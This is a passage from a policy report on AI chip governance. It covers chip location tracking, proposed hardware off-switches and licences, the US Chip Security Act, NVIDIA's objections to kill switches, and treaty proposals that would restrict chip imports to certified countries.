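| An authorisation that slows or stops an AI chip when it expires | Proposed, with no published working prototype |
| Authorisation that needs the signatures of several governments | An idea without a detailed design |

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration on H100s relied on the chips' existing ability to prove their identity. The monitoring software is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. When NVIDIA announced it, the company said the software would only read data and couldn't change how the chips operated.

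The extra circuits may take up fairly little of the chip. Petrie's design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors in each block. That comes to at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate leaves little margin, because payment cards need a good deal of extra circuitry to protect similar functions.

Time is a bigger problem than cost. Ansari says off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences still need research and development, on the same timetable as the secure meters described earlier, so they might not be widespread until 2032 to 2034. They also depend on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could end sometime between about 2032 and 2036. Governments might therefore lose the ability to require these mechanisms at about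 the time they become available.

Ansari advises governments to pay for the research but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want offline licensing as part of a global "pause button", also accept that some of the hardware is not ready. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing.

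The delay matters less for a national licence, because a national authority can send an inspector or an order to the cloud provider. Ansari finds that hardware off-switches suit treaties, where governments may not trust each other's officials, but offers little support for using them in domestic regulation.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which would address the smuggling of AI chips to China. It would make the Commerce Department require some way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the stock. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

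The bill would not create a chip-level licence. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, lists on-site audits and legal attestations as possible mechanisms alongside location trackers, so an exporter could perhaps comply without changing the chip. An earlier version from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year to require location verification, using technology that was feasible at the time. The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 also requires the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Any move from tracking chips to controlling them would probably start with that study.

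CBO expects the government to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. That is less than three idle days of the 100,000-chip cluster would cost. The estimate leaves out most of what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms, because the conditions of an export licence aren't a new mandate under budget rules.

The committee vote was 42 to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*), and the bill is now close to becoming law. By early November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed agreed to keep it in the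 final version. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

### What the chip makers say

The industry has opposed both tracking and off-switches, but its objections to tracking have weakened. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes NVIDIA had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that officials could audit where the companies' chips are. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the earlier estimate. Tracking is evidently feasible, but nobody has done it on the scale that the bill implies.

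The case against off-switches is stronger. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips is a permanent weakness that hostile people could exploit, and that engineers should remove such weaknesses instead of adding them. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have kept a key to. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access put users off.

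A chip-level licence could be fully public, with the condition written into the buyer's contract and the design open to outside engineers. This would address the complaint about secret backdoors, but the licensing system could still be a single point of failure. If a fault in it stopped all 20.2 million frontier chips for one day, the lost computing would be worth about $970 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is nearly the $1 billion of damage that counts as a catastrophe in two of the bills in the previous section.

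Good design could reduce the risk. Groups of chips could have different expiry dates and keys, so that one fault wouldn't affect them all. A chip could slow down over several days, which would give its owner time to report a mistake. NVIDIA also points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use its chips, but a law could limit the mechanism to the most powerful data-centre models. Even with these measures, the danger of an accidental shutdown would be greater than it is now. To accept that danger, a government would have to believe that the mechanism might prevent something much worse, and that ordinary orders to developers and cloud companies wouldn't be enough.

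The other objection is that foreign customers won't buy chips that an American official can switch off. There is some evidence for this. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor. NVIDIA denied it, but the suspicion alone caused trouble. The objection is weaker for China, because American law already keeps the best chips out and few sales are left to lose there. The larger loss would be in countries that can buy freely today and might prefer a Chinese chip that American officials can't switch off.

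Ansari considers the political problem more serious than the technical one, because remote disablement would give great power over other countries, above all to the United States. The June letter to Anthropic is unlikely to have reassured foreign governments. The usual suggestion is to require signatures from several governments. But if every government had to sign, one slow government could also stop the chips, and nobody has worked out what should happen then.

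### When the developer can train somewhere else

A revocation binds a developer only where the authority can enforce it. A company that has lost its licence in one country may be able to rent or build a cluster in another. The first country can still refuse to let the company sell the finished model within its borders, as the EU can under the AI Act. This may be the only leverage available to a country without a chip industry or much cloud computing. But a ban on sales comes after training, when the weights already exist.

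Belfield proposes to close the gap by controlling which countries get the chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check whether each country had adequate rules for frontier training. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips. A government that wanted a domestic AI industry would then have a reason to license frontier runs, and a developer that had lost its licence would face similar rules in any country with enough new chips for a frontier run.

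The agreement would place the heaviest obligations on the countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. They would have to refuse sales to uncertified countries, including friendly ones, and accept an international body's judgement about who could buy from them. Belfield would have them start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a registry. They would then track chips from one owner to the next, with random audits, and eventually add security features to the chips themselves.

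These countries would lose money and some control over their own trade policy. Eastland reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would have American officials negotiate with allies over such sales and then impose controls on foreign companies anyway. If allies need that much pressure to restrict exports to one rival, they may be slow to accept a rule that covers every uncertified country. Belfield thinks building these institutions could take years or decades, and relies on access to chips to give countries a reason to join.

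Losing certification would also take effect slowly. The country couldn't import new chips, but it would keep the ones it had. If the largest runs kept growing four- to five-fold a year, a country with frozen stocks would fall behind the frontier by a factor of 16 to 25 in two years. But if algorithms improved at the three-fold annual rate used earlier, its old chips could by then do what would previously have taken nine times as many. An import ban could therefore keep a country behind the frontier fairly well, but it wouldn't keep it below a fixed level of danger for long.

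The most useful step for a country that wants to start now is probably an agreement with the few other countries that have large clusters to recognise each other's revocations. Each country would refuse chips and cloud contracts to a developer that had lost its licence in any of the others, perhaps after holding a short hearing of its own. The agreement would need no new hardware or international agency. A developer could still go to a country that hadn't joined, but it would have to find tens of thousands of advanced chips there before it could train a frontier model.
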